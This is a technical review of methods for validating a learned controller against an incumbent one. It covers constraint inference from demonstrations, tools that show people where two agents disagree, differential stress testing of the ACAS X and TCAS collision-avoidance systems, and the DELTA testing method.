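If an action has caused no trouble in n independent uses, its true rate of trouble could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such uses, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent that took the action at every five-minute step, or 288 times a day, could cause trouble about three times a day. Readings from the same afternoon are not independent, so 300 log entries may amount to only a few dozen independent tests.

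Before relaxing a limit, engineers should find out who asked for it and what damage it was meant to prevent. They should check what commands the equipment received and what the plant did afterwards. This check should preferably use a sensor that neither controller relies on, and it should run long enough for that kind of damage to show. They should also count the separate occasions that support the change and check whether these cover the weather and load in which the agent would use the action.

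They can then replay the log with the relaxed limit and list every decision that changes. Some of the new decisions will probably go beyond anything the incumbent did. If the incumbent never ran the water warmer than 46°F and someone raises the limit from 45°F to 48°F, the log has evidence for only the first degree of the increase. A cautious team would stop at 46°F, restrict the change to the conditions in which the incumbent used that setting, and have an operator watch at first.

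### Actions that the incumbent never takes

All of this works only if the incumbent has taken the action, and the comparison in the cooling trials had the same limitation. Suppose the incumbent always sets 44°F, the written maximum is 46°F, and the building would be comfortable at 48°F. Even years of logs would contain no evidence that the maximum is too low. Researchers who learn treatment policies from hospital records sometimes impose a similar limitation on purpose, by letting the policy choose only among treatments that clinicians often gave.

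Engineers can reduce the problem by running step 5 on the agent's own preferences. For each logged state, they lift one constraint, let the agent choose again, and record how much its predicted energy use falls. They then add up these reductions for each constraint and rank all 83 by how much energy use each appears to add, whether or not the incumbent ever came near it. The facility manager can use the ranking to pick the few limits worth discussing. The ranking gives no evidence that relaxing a limit is safe, so the operators could then try a slightly higher setting under supervision to get the missing data.

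### Inferring constraints from behaviour

The field of inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from the actions a controller didn't take, whereas the check so far starts from those the incumbent did take. If a controller repeatedly passes up an action that would have earned more reward, a constraint may have ruled it out. An algorithm takes the reward and a record of the controller's behaviour, called demonstrations, and infers a likely set of constraints. Engineers could compare that set with the limits they wrote for the agent and re-examine any limit that isn't reflected in the incumbent's behaviour.

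Scobee and Sastry gave the problem its standard form. They assume that the controller usually prefers higher reward but sometimes settles for less. If ξ is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, then its probability under a set of constraints C is

P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

if ξ obeys every constraint in C, and zero otherwise. R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. The number β describes how closely the controller pursues reward, from zero for random behaviour to very large for a perfect optimiser. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all the trajectories that C permits, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential form comes from earlier work on inferring rewards, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents it as background.

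For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

P(D | C) = [exp(βR(ξ₁)) × … × exp(βR(ξ_N))] / Z(C)^N

The numerator is the same for every C that forbids none of the demonstrations, so the most likely C is the one of these with the smallest Z(C). It forbids as much as possible of what the controller would otherwise have been likely to do, without forbidding anything it did in the demonstrations.

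In an invented example, a driver can take route A, B or C, and with no constraints would choose them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. The driver takes B on all ten observed trips. If A is closed, the probability of choosing B rises from 0.39 to 0.975, which makes the ten trips about 9,500 times more likely. Closing C as well makes them only another 1.3 times more likely. The trips are therefore strong evidence that A is closed but almost no evidence about C, because with A closed and C open, there would still be a 78% chance that the driver never used C in ten trips.

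The main difficulty with the approach is telling a forbidden action from an unattractive one, because a controller avoids both. The algorithm can separate them only if its information about the reward is accurate enough to predict how often the controller would have chosen the action if allowed, and if there are enough demonstrations that an allowed action would probably have appeared in them.

Under this formula, closing C still raises the likelihood slightly, so without some limit on what can be forbidden, the best answer is always to forbid everything that the demonstrations don't contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the fit to the data barely improves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to limit the constraints,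 a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set.

They tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations of a trip from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It recovered several kinds of constraint correctly, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move would be rare on such a trip even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations gave little evidence of the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the inferred constraints matched the data closely, but many of them were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three patches of clear floor as forbidden.

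*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and co-workers, 2020) extended the method to problems too large for a grid. A neural network gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training raises the scores of what the demonstrator did, lowers the scores of what an agent does when it pursues the reward under the current constraints, and penalizes forbidding too much. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state values had to stay out of the region where its position x was below −3. Both the method and a rival based on imitation matched the demonstrator's performance.

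Anwar and colleagues moved the learned constraints to different robots, including one with two disabled legs. With the rival method's constraints, the new robots broke no limits, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints altogether. Those constraints forbade far too much, yet a count of violations alone would have ranked them as perfect. This is a good reason to report lost reward alongside violations in any test of a safety filter.

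These methods usually take the reward as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of reward and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so the data can't identify both. For example, a cooling plant operator who avoids a certain setting to spare an old chiller has a different aim from the agent. An algorithm given a reward based only on energy use would report a constraint instead of this difference in aims.

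Even with the right reward, the inferred constraint may not be the rule that the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, a larger set than the failures themselves. A careful driver never hits a tree and never gets into a position from which hitting one is certain. The demonstrations contain neither, so no algorithm can distinguish the two using the data alone. The size of the set depends on how quickly the vehicle can turn and stop. In simulations with about 200 demonstrations for each of two cars, the set was larger for the less agile car.

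Constraints inferred from a slow system can therefore be too strict for a faster one. A similar problem could arise in a building. If the incumbent adjusts the chillers once an hour, it has to keep the water temperature well below the limit because it can't correct a rise quickly. An agent that acts every five minutes could safely run closer to the limit, but a constraint inferred from the incumbent's log would prevent it from doing so.

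Many methods of inferring constraints need either live experiments or records of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that instead learns a model of the system from safe demonstrations, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions, and predicts what would have followed. When a changed version scores better than the original, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Across four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions was 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for the main competing method. In five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the inferred constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than agents trained with the competing method's constraints, although they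 received less reward on three of the tasks.

The reasoning behind this step is exact only if the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under the constraints. Zhang and colleagues prove the result under that assumption, which they don't expect to hold exactly in practice. In one test, they used a simpler version of the method to estimate a single boundary, at x = −3, from one demonstration. The estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstration was further from optimal. The second estimate would forbid nearly a full unit of permitted space.

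This is a serious problem for a plant owner, because the usual reason to buy a learned controller is that the incumbent is far from optimal. The cooling agent saved energy by using colder tower water than the incumbent did. An algorithm that assumed the incumbent was optimal would wrongly infer that a constraint forbade colder water, because the incumbent avoided it even though it scored better. A rule that always commands the same setpoint causes a similar problem, since under the likelihood model it looks like a controller with no other choice.

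Occasional mistakes by the incumbent have the opposite effect. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so it can miss a real limit that the incumbent breaks once a summer. In 2020, Anwar and colleagues named learning from the logs of plant controllers as a next step. The 2026 experiments still used simulated mazes and robots, with demonstrators that pursued the same reward the algorithm was given.

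## Showing people where two controllers differ

Tracing a barred action through an agent's filters takes time, and two controllers can disagree far too often for engineers to trace every case. They have to choose which disagreements to examine. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of simulated drivers on the same reward for the same length of time. In 1,000 short drives, the drivers in a pair still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. Several research groups have worked on picking out the few disagreements that matter, and some have tested the results on people.

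### One agent leads and the other branches off

An earlier algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a separate video summary of each agent. It selects states where the agent's best action has a much higher action value than its second-best. These states are often the same for two good agents, and the agents often act alike in them, so their summaries can look similar even if the agents differ everywhere else.

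The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which Amitai and Amir presented in *I Don't Think So* (2021), compares the agents directly in a simulator:

1. Put one agent, the leader, in control. In each state it reaches, query the second agent for the action it would take.
2. If the two actions differ, save the state. Let the second agent take over from there for a fixed number of steps (five in the experiments) and record the states it reaches.
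3. Rewind the simulator to the saved state and let the leader continue to the next disagreement.
4. After ten simulations, pair each branch with what the leader did over the same steps, and score each pair by how far apart the two agents ended up.
5. Keep the five pairs with the highest scores, skipping any that largely repeat another, and turn them into video clips.

Each clip covers ten states: four before the disagreement, the disagreement itself and five after it. Both agents appear on screen together. The agents then swap roles and the process runs again, because the first run only compares them in states that the leader reaches. If a cautious leader never gets into a difficult situation, the clips from its run can't show how the other agent would get out of one.

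### Scoring a disagreement by where it leads

The two agents' action values may be on different scales, so the algorithm divides each agent's values by the largest absolute value that agent assigns to anything. An agent's value for a state, V(s), is then its highest scaled action value there. If the leader ends in state x and the other agent ends in state y, the score is

importance = |[V_L(x) + V_D(x)] − [V_L(y) + V_D(y)]|

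where V_L is the leader's estimate and V_D is the other agent's.

Suppose the leader values x at 0.80 and y at 0.50, while the other agent values them at 0.70 and 0.60. The sums are 1.50 for x and 1.10 for y, so the importance is 0.40. (These numbers are invented.)

Amitai and Amir also considered scoring the first action alone, by how much each agent prefers its own choice to the other's. But a strong preference may make no lasting difference. For example, two driving agents may each come up behind a slow lorry in the middle lane. One overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and each gives the other's move a low value. Ten seconds later, both are back in the middle lane ahead of the lorry at the same speed. A score based on the first action would rank this disagreement highly, but the end-state score is zero because both agents reach the same state. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning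 Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports a similar weakness in a method that changes one action at a time, since the effect of a single action is often negligible or easy to reverse.

The end-state score leaves out the reward earned on the way, so two cooling controllers that bring the water to the same temperature would score zero even if one used far more electricity. Including that reward would fix this.

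The other gap, which is harder to spot, is that the agents' opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose the leader values x at 0.8 and y at 0.5, while the other agent values x at 0.5 and y at 0.8. Each strongly favours its own result, but the two agents' values add up to 1.3 for both x and y, so the importance is zero. The formula gives high scores when both agents' estimates favour the same end state, so it is better at finding one agent's mistakes than at finding a difference in aims. Taking the absolute difference between each agent's values for x and y, then adding the two differences, would give this case a score of 0.6.

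### What viewers learned from the clips

Amitai and Amir tested the method on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. They trained three agents: an expert that scored 110,000 on average, one with half the training that scored 50,000, and one less able to see oncoming cars that scored 55,000. They recruited 74 people online and showed each either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos for all three pairs of agents. Participants picked the better player in each pair and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

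The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. The reported effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) were 0.488 and 0.486 for the pairs that included the expert and 0.244 for the other pair. For right-or-wrong answers, this correlation equals the difference between the groups' success rates, so the gains were about 49, 49 and 24 percentage points. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the videos or how confident they were when they chose correctly.

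The two largest gains may be due in large part to an unlucky clip in the expert's HIGHLIGHTS video. The clip showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs, and Amitai and Amir suspect that it led some viewers to comment that the expert seemed indecisive. The 24-point gain on the pair without the expert is probably a better guide to what the method adds.

There is less evidence that the clips help people describe how the agents behave. The Frogger participants wrote down reasons for their choices, and Amitai and Amir quote a few of these but do not score them for accuracy. A viewer who picks the right agent because it "was making slightly stronger moves" may still be unable to say when the two would differ.

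The Frogger study also changed two things at once: the DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents start from the same state, and saw only the disagreements with the highest scores. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) separated these two changes. Its 280 participants corrected an agent that was collecting coloured balls on a grid, then decided whether to accept an updated version. One group saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, another saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group got only a notice of the update.

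People who saw the board with the largest difference did better than every other group, including those who saw a random board, at judging which version was better across a fixed set of 18 boards. They were most useful as a check on bad updates, judging 72.7% of the harmful ones correctly. People who saw the board they had corrected judged only 42.0% correctly, which is worse than a coin toss, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. Satisfaction ratings were about the same in all three groups that saw demonstrations, so asking engineers whether they like a comparison tool is a poor way to find out if it works.

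Showing only the largest difference can also mislead. If a new controller is slightly worse on 17 boards and much better on one, viewers will see only the board where it is better. Showing the largest difference in each direction, along with a count of how often each controller did better, would reduce this risk.

### Describing a controller as an exception to a known one

An engineer who has worked with the incumbent's rules for years might prefer a description that lists only the exceptions, such as "same as the current rules, except on cool nights". Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this idea in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants memorised a simple rule for moving through a maze, then used a decision tree to predict what a different agent would do. Some trees showed all of the agent's actions, and others showed only those that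 differed from the memorised rule.

The trees of exceptions, which relied on the memorised rule, never did significantly better than the complete trees. People were faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and their speed did not differ significantly when the tree of exceptions was much smaller. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 for failing practice questions, so these results describe the more capable participants.

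The largest trees had only ten end points, but a plant's rule book can be much longer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that plan from explicit beliefs and goals, found that leaving out what two options have in common shortens long explanations considerably. But that evaluation measured length, and Narayanan and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter explanation may not always be easier to use. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts simulated car crashes with alternative actions that would have avoided them, but this did not help the participants diagnose or correct the failures.

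### Separating different aims from different ability

Gajcin and colleagues look for the kind of disagreement that the end-state score can cancel out, in which two competent agents pursue different aims. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, but let each branch run for up to ten steps. They attribute a disagreement to preference if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choices. A function called softmax converts each agent's action values into shares that add up to one, and the average of the two top shares must exceed 0.8.
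- The agents value the state in which they disagree about equally, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- After the branches end, each agent values its own end state about as highly as the other agent values its own, again to within 0.1.

The invented case with values of 0.8 and 0.5 would meet the third condition, because each agent values its own result at 0.8.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. They compared a cautious agent, which got no reward for progress along the road and merged behind the other car, with agents that gave increasing weight to progress.

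| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Attributed to preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The zero in the first row is correct because that agent also merged behind the other car, while the other three merged in front. The method also attributed no disagreements to preference when the two agents had the same reward, or when one had too little training to learn the task. But even in the last row, about two thirds of the disagreements failed at least one condition.

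Gajcin and colleagues then compared the end states one measurement at a time and reported those that differed significantly. The cautious agent tended to end up at a lower speed, for example. Such a list would suit a cooling plant better than video would, since a plant's state is mostly numbers. However, they did not test the method on people, and they set the thresholds by hand. The third condition also depends on each agent's estimate of its own success, so if an agent overrates a bad result, its lack of skill can look like a preference.

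### Choosing decision points against a fixed rule

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022), a Brown University thesis, comes closer to the case of an agent replacing a rule-based system. It compares an agent that always follows its own policy with one that switches permanently to a baseline policy when it first reaches some state s. The impact of s is the expected total reward without the switch minus the expected total reward with it, both counted from the start of the run. Everything before s is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the impact equals the chance of reaching s, discounted for delay, multiplied by the value lost by switching there.

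Lee used a small grid with a goal and a lava pit to compare the best possible policy with one that takes the shortest path. The difference in action values is largest at the square next to the lava. Lee's measure instead picks out a square next to the start, because it also counts the chance of reaching a square and everything the baseline would do afterwards.

The second test used blackjack, with the dealer's fixed rule (keep drawing until the total is at least 17) as the baseline. The decision with the greatest impact came when the player had 16 and the dealer had 5. (Lee's text also gives the dealer's total as 10 at one point, but the reported outcomes fit 5.) Under the best policy, the player stands and wins 42% of the time. A player who switches to the dealer's rule has to draw, wins about 25% of the time and goes over 21 in 62% of hands.

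Lee's method doesn't need value estimates from the dealer's rule, which contains none, because it calculates the value of both policies from the rules of the game. This requires a finite list of states and the probability of every move between them, which nobody has for a plant with 50 continuous readings. Lee suggests grouping continuous states into bins and estimating the rest by sampling. Lee did not run a user study.

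Lee's algorithm also searches only for the state where switching to the baseline would reduce performance the most. That is enough when the agent is already optimal, but the owner of a learned controller on trial should also look for the states where switching to the incumbent would improve performance the most.

### Incumbents without value estimates

DISAGREEMENTS and the method of Gajcin and colleagues both require action values from each controller, and most incumbent controllers have none. For example, the baseline in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) raises the heating setpoint in an occupied room when the temperature falls more than 0.5°C below the comfort range. In an empty room, it sets heating to 18°C and cooling to 27°C. These rules produce a command but no estimate of how much worse another command would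 be.

One workaround is to rank disagreements using only the learned agent's values, but then errors in those values also affect the ranking. If the agent wrongly assigns the same value to its own end state and the incumbent's, the disagreement scores zero and nobody sees it.

Engineers could instead fit a value function to the incumbent's log by training a model to predict the energy use that followed each state. This works best in states the incumbent often visited, but an agent with a different strategy will lead the plant into other states. The value function also scores the incumbent on energy use alone, even if the operator was trying to protect an old chiller.

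The most promising option is probably to score each branch by its results, such as the energy used and the time spent outside temperature limits, instead of by the controllers' own estimates. Solomon and colleagues chose their boards in a similar way, using the scores the two policies achieved. Engineers would need to run each branch long enough for the consequences to appear. Five steps of a cooling controller cover only 25 minutes, but the benefit of charging a storage tank at midday may not show until evening.

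Branching comparisons still need a simulator that can return to a saved state. The model in the 2021 cooling trials would not have been enough, because it did not predict the full state needed to choose the next action. For tower water, the researchers compared similar moments from the logs instead. A digital twin could run the branches, but a fault in the twin could create differences that would not occur in the real plant.

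A human operator is harder still to include, because with 2,000 disagreements and ten steps in each branch, the operator would have to make 20,000 extra decisions. Engineers could train a model to imitate the operator and use it to run the branches, then ask the operator about the few disagreements that score highest. Asking the operator matters because in some of these disagreements the imitation will be wrong and the operator would have agreed with the agent.

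## Searching simulators for cases where only one controller fails

A disagreement matters most when it leads one controller into an accident that the other avoids. If both controllers are good, such cases may not turn up in thousands of ordinary simulations, so engineers have to search for them. Researchers did this in aviation, where a computer-optimised system was the candidate to replace one built from hand-written rules.

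### How the two systems decide

Airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft. When a collision may be less than a minute away, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has been in wide use since the mid-1990s. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) was the candidate to replace it.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how each controller works. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would pass too close too soon, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then gives the gentlest instruction that achieves a required minimum separation. Many other rules cover special cases, and changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard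 to predict.

ACAS X looks up its decision in a table of costs. Its designers calculated the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision. For each combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds, previous advice and time remaining, they computed the expected cost of every possible instruction. They assigned a large cost to a collision and a small one to an alert or a reversed instruction. The calculation allows for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond slowly.

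ACAS X is a learned controller only in the broad sense that optimisation produced its decisions. It is not a trained neural network, although researchers have since used neural networks to compress its table.

### One stream of random numbers for two simulators

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its basic method searches a simulator for the most likely way one system can fail. Likelihood matters because a strange enough scenario will defeat almost any system. For example, no driver can avoid an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment.

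Differential adaptive stress testing extends this to two systems. It runs two copies of the simulator. Both aircraft carry ACAS X in one copy and TCAS in the other, and they start in the same positions in each. Random numbers determine how the pilots turn, climb and change speed when they have no instruction to follow.

The search controls those random numbers through seeds, each of which is a number that fixes what the random number generator will produce. At each one-second step, it picks a seed and gives it to both copies. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the seed sequences tried so far. This method returns more often to branches that scored well, sometimes adds a new branch, and completes each run with random seeds.

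The FAA supplied both systems as compiled software, so the search could not read or set their internal state. To return to a promising moment, it restarted the encounter and replayed the same seeds. Engineers could use this method for the branching comparisons of learned agents in a simulator that cannot save its state but lets them set the random seed.

Over a whole path, the score is

R_E·F₁ − d₁·(1 − F₁) − R_E·F₂ + d₂·(1 − F₂) + Σ(log ρ₁ + log ρ₂)

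The subscript 1 refers to the ACAS X copy and 2 to the TCAS copy. F is 1 if the aircraft have a near mid-air collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and 0 otherwise. R_E is a fixed bonus, d is the distance at closest approach, and ρ is the probability density of the pilots' behaviour at each step. A path therefore scores well if ACAS X fails, TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart, and the pilots behave plausibly in both copies.

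If both systems fail, the two bonuses cancel. If neither fails, the distances contribute d₂ − d₁, so even before the search has found a failure, it can move towards encounters where ACAS X does worse. In tests of ACAS X alone, the tree search found more near misses as its computing time increased, while plain random simulation found none in the same time.

The formula doesn't always select the most likely one-sided failure, because d₂ still counts after the search has found one. The ACAS X failures that Lee and colleagues describe have densities from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ down to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, a gap of about 35 in natural logarithms, or 70 if both copies differ by that much. If distances are in feet and aren't rescaled, another 70 feet of separation in the TCAS copy would offset the larger gap.

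The two copies also stop matching once the systems give different advice. The same seed can then produce different pilot behaviour in each copy, so TCAS may avoid a near miss partly by luck, and the search favours seeds where this happens. Restarting both copies many times from the moment their advice differs, with new random numbers, and comparing how often each fails would be a useful check.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

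Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations for cases where only ACAS X failed, then for cases where only the other system failed. The starting situations came from a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data. Each search returned the ten highest-scoring paths from every starting situation.

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
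| Paths with a near mid-air collision | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations behind those paths | 10 | 22 |

The search spent 3,000 iterations on each start looking for failures, and a longer search might have found more, so these results don't show that ACAS X fails in 28 of every 27,000 encounters. The number of starts is a better count than the number of paths, because several paths from one start may be small variations on a single failure. If the 32 starts had been equally likely to expose either system, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20.

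Even a count of separate weaknesses is a poor measure of how often they cause harm. Suppose one system has a single weakness that causes a failure once in 10,000 encounters, and another has ten weaknesses that each cause a failure once in 10 million encounters. A perfect search would find ten times as many weaknesses in the second system, although the first fails 100 times as often.

Estimating a failure rate requires sampling encounters at their natural frequency or correcting for sampling them differently. In three large sets of simulated encounters, a near mid-air collision was less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. The probability was 17% lower in the set of about 75 million encounters, 20% lower in the set of about 6 million and 54% lower in the set of about 100,000. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that their searches agree with these results, but the large sets are much better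 evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

But those percentages are net figures. A 20% reduction could mean that ACAS X prevents 20 of every 100 near misses and causes no new ones, or that it prevents 50 and causes 30. The differential search shows that ACAS X does cause some new near misses, and what those encounters look like.

### The cost of alerting later

The searches showed that ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many needless alerts. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 aircraft and TCAS alerted 252,656. Waiting can also improve the advice, because when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it may be unclear which will end up above the other. Katz and colleagues explain that the optimised policy waits until this becomes clearer.

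The delay can be dangerous when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another in level flight. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and the aircraft climbs 400 feet in that time. The simulation uses a quarter of the acceleration of gravity for an ordinary climb or descent instruction, and levelling off at that rate would take another ten seconds and 400 feet. TCAS gave its instructions earlier, and the two aircraft passed safely.

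In another failure, two aircraft were turning towards each other when ACAS X told them to cross in altitude, nine seconds before the near miss. After the pilots' delay, only four seconds remained.

Another case fits this explanation less well, though Lee and colleagues use it to illustrate the harm of late alerts. Two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. It then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. When the same encounter was run with TCAS, it issued no alert and there was no near miss, so an earlier alert can't be what saved the aircraft. The fault seems to lie as much in ACAS X's instructions after the crossing as in the timing of its first alert.

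ACAS X does not always alert later than TCAS. In three of the four TCAS failures that Lee and colleagues describe, ACAS X gave advice earlier. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on, and TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude. By the time the pilots responded, the instructions were pushing the aircraft back together. TCAS then reversed its instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the near miss came at the third crossing. ACAS X issued its instructions slightly earlier, directing the aircraft to cross, and did not change them. Lee and colleagues suggest that its better tracking of the other aircraft's altitude may have helped.

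### What the developers did with the findings

Lee and colleagues judged every ACAS X failure from the differential search to be operationally rare. They reported their findings to the development team, and the results formed part of the case for certification. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The paper mentions no change to alert timing as a result of the search. It presents late alerting as a trade-off between handling rare encounters at high vertical speed and avoiding needless alerts in far more common ones.

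This search would not have found a fault that both systems share. Lee and colleagues also tested ACAS X alone with three aircraft and found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages and the same climb-rate instruction. Both development teams were already working on this problem.

The search also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not expose weaknesses that depend on bad sensor readings or pilots who ignore the advice. Because of limits like these, developers use several forms of evidence. Katz and colleagues describe random simulation for estimating collision risk, with special sampling methods for very rare events. Stress tests can find weaknesses but can't guarantee that none remain. Formal methods can give guarantees, but only under the assumptions built into the mathematical model.

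Flight tests then check the simulations against real aircraft. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters during development, followed by a nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations. That evaluation led to changes in the logic for warning pilots of nearby traffic and in the tracking software. Once in service, both systems broadcast details whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these messages to look for problems.

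### A challenger trained on the agent's own logs

A near mid-air collision is easy to recognise, but a controller can also do badly by using too much energy or taking too long, without breaking any limit. The method that He and colleagues call DELTA looks for these shortfalls. It needs no existing second controller, because it trains one from the logs of the agent under test:

1. Run the agent for two hours from starting states that software keeps altering to provoke failures. Record every state, action and reward.
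2. Train a challenger on this log alone, with no further practice in the simulator.
3. Start both agents from the same state, and report an issue if the challenger's total reward is higher by more than the threshold δ.
4. Keep altering the starting states for another two hours. Favour those that lead to unfamiliar states, give the challenger a large lead, or send the two agents along different routes.

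He and colleagues tried three training methods for the challenger. BCQ, which found the most issues, keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the log.

They tested DELTA on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging a two-part pendulum up to a target height (Acrobot), and making a one-legged robot and a two-legged robot move forward (Hopper and Walker2D). The table gives averages for the BCQ challengers. The last column gives the number of cells that contain at least one issue when the starting states are divided into a grid.

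| Task | Agent's mean reward | Challenger's mean reward | Issues | Grid cells with an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

The average is the 2,518 issues per task mentioned earlier.

### When any shortfall counts

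With δ at zero, the counts mix serious failures with trivial ones. MountainCar deducts one point per step, so an agent that reaches the top in 130 steps has an "issue" if a challenger does it in 129. When He and colleagues grouped similar runs, the 3,752 issues fell into only three or four patterns of behaviour.

CartPole is different because its score is capped at 500. An agent that balances the pole for all 500 steps cannot lose, so every issue means the agent let the pole fall or the cart run off the track. CartPole's 106 issues may well deserve more attention than Acrobot's 5,450.

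A high count also doesn't mean that the challenger is the better controller. The search found the most issues on Acrobot, even though the challenger's average reward there was lower than the agent's. Two equally good controllers will each win from some starting states, and a search that looks only for one side's wins can collect thousands of them. Lee and colleagues searched in both directions, but He and colleagues don't report how often the agent beat the challenger.

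It would help to publish the counts for several values of δ, including one large enough to matter to the owner. Another useful control would be to use a second copy of the agent, trained the same way but with a different random seed, as the challenger. The number of issues it exposes would show how many to expect from ordinary variation in training.

He and colleagues tried a stricter rule for simulators with random disturbances. They ran each agent five times from the same start and reported an issue only if a statistical test favoured the challenger at the 5% level. On a version of Hopper with random wind, DELTA found 88 issues, compared with 1,739 on the ordinary version. Running each start five times leaves time for perhaps a fifth as many starts, which alone would cut the count to about 350. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from the wind and the stricter test.

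Under that test, two identical agents with five runs each would still produce a false issue from about one start in 20. The test also requires a lead to be consistent but sets no minimum size for it.

### Comparison with other search methods

DELTA found 50.2% more issues than the best competing method, averaged over the five tasks, with margins of 34% to 92% on individual tasks. The competing methods, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and GMT, used the same challenger to judge the agent. Some advantage for DELTA is unsurprising, because its search is guided partly by the size of the challenger's lead, which decides whether a start counts as an issue, while the other methods were designed to find crashes.

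The comparison also leaves out random testing, which can be hard to beat. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) measured how many tests each method needed to find its first task failure in agents that failed less than 1% of the time. On Cart Pole, random testing needed 492 tests on average, while MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each needed more than 2,100. Both were also slightly worse than random testing on a moon-landing task, but better on Mountain Car. The study counted failures rather than shortfalls in reward, so its results don't apply directly here, but they show that beating these two methods doesn't guarantee beating random testing.

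Retraining provides better evidence that DELTA finds something useful. After He and colleagues trained each agent further on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it, average reward rose on all five tasks, including by 12% for the two-legged robot. The robot's failures on starting states already known to cause trouble fell from 252 to 6. A fresh search, which is the fairer measure, still found 105 failures, a drop of more than half. The experiment lacked a control agent given the same amount of extra training on ordinary runs, which would show how much of the gain came from the particular runs DELTA found.

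### What an unbeaten agent shows

He and colleagues claim that the test is informative either way. If the challenger wins, it has found something to improve. If it can't win, they say, this confirms that the agent is already "near-optimal", even though nobody knows what the best possible controller would do.

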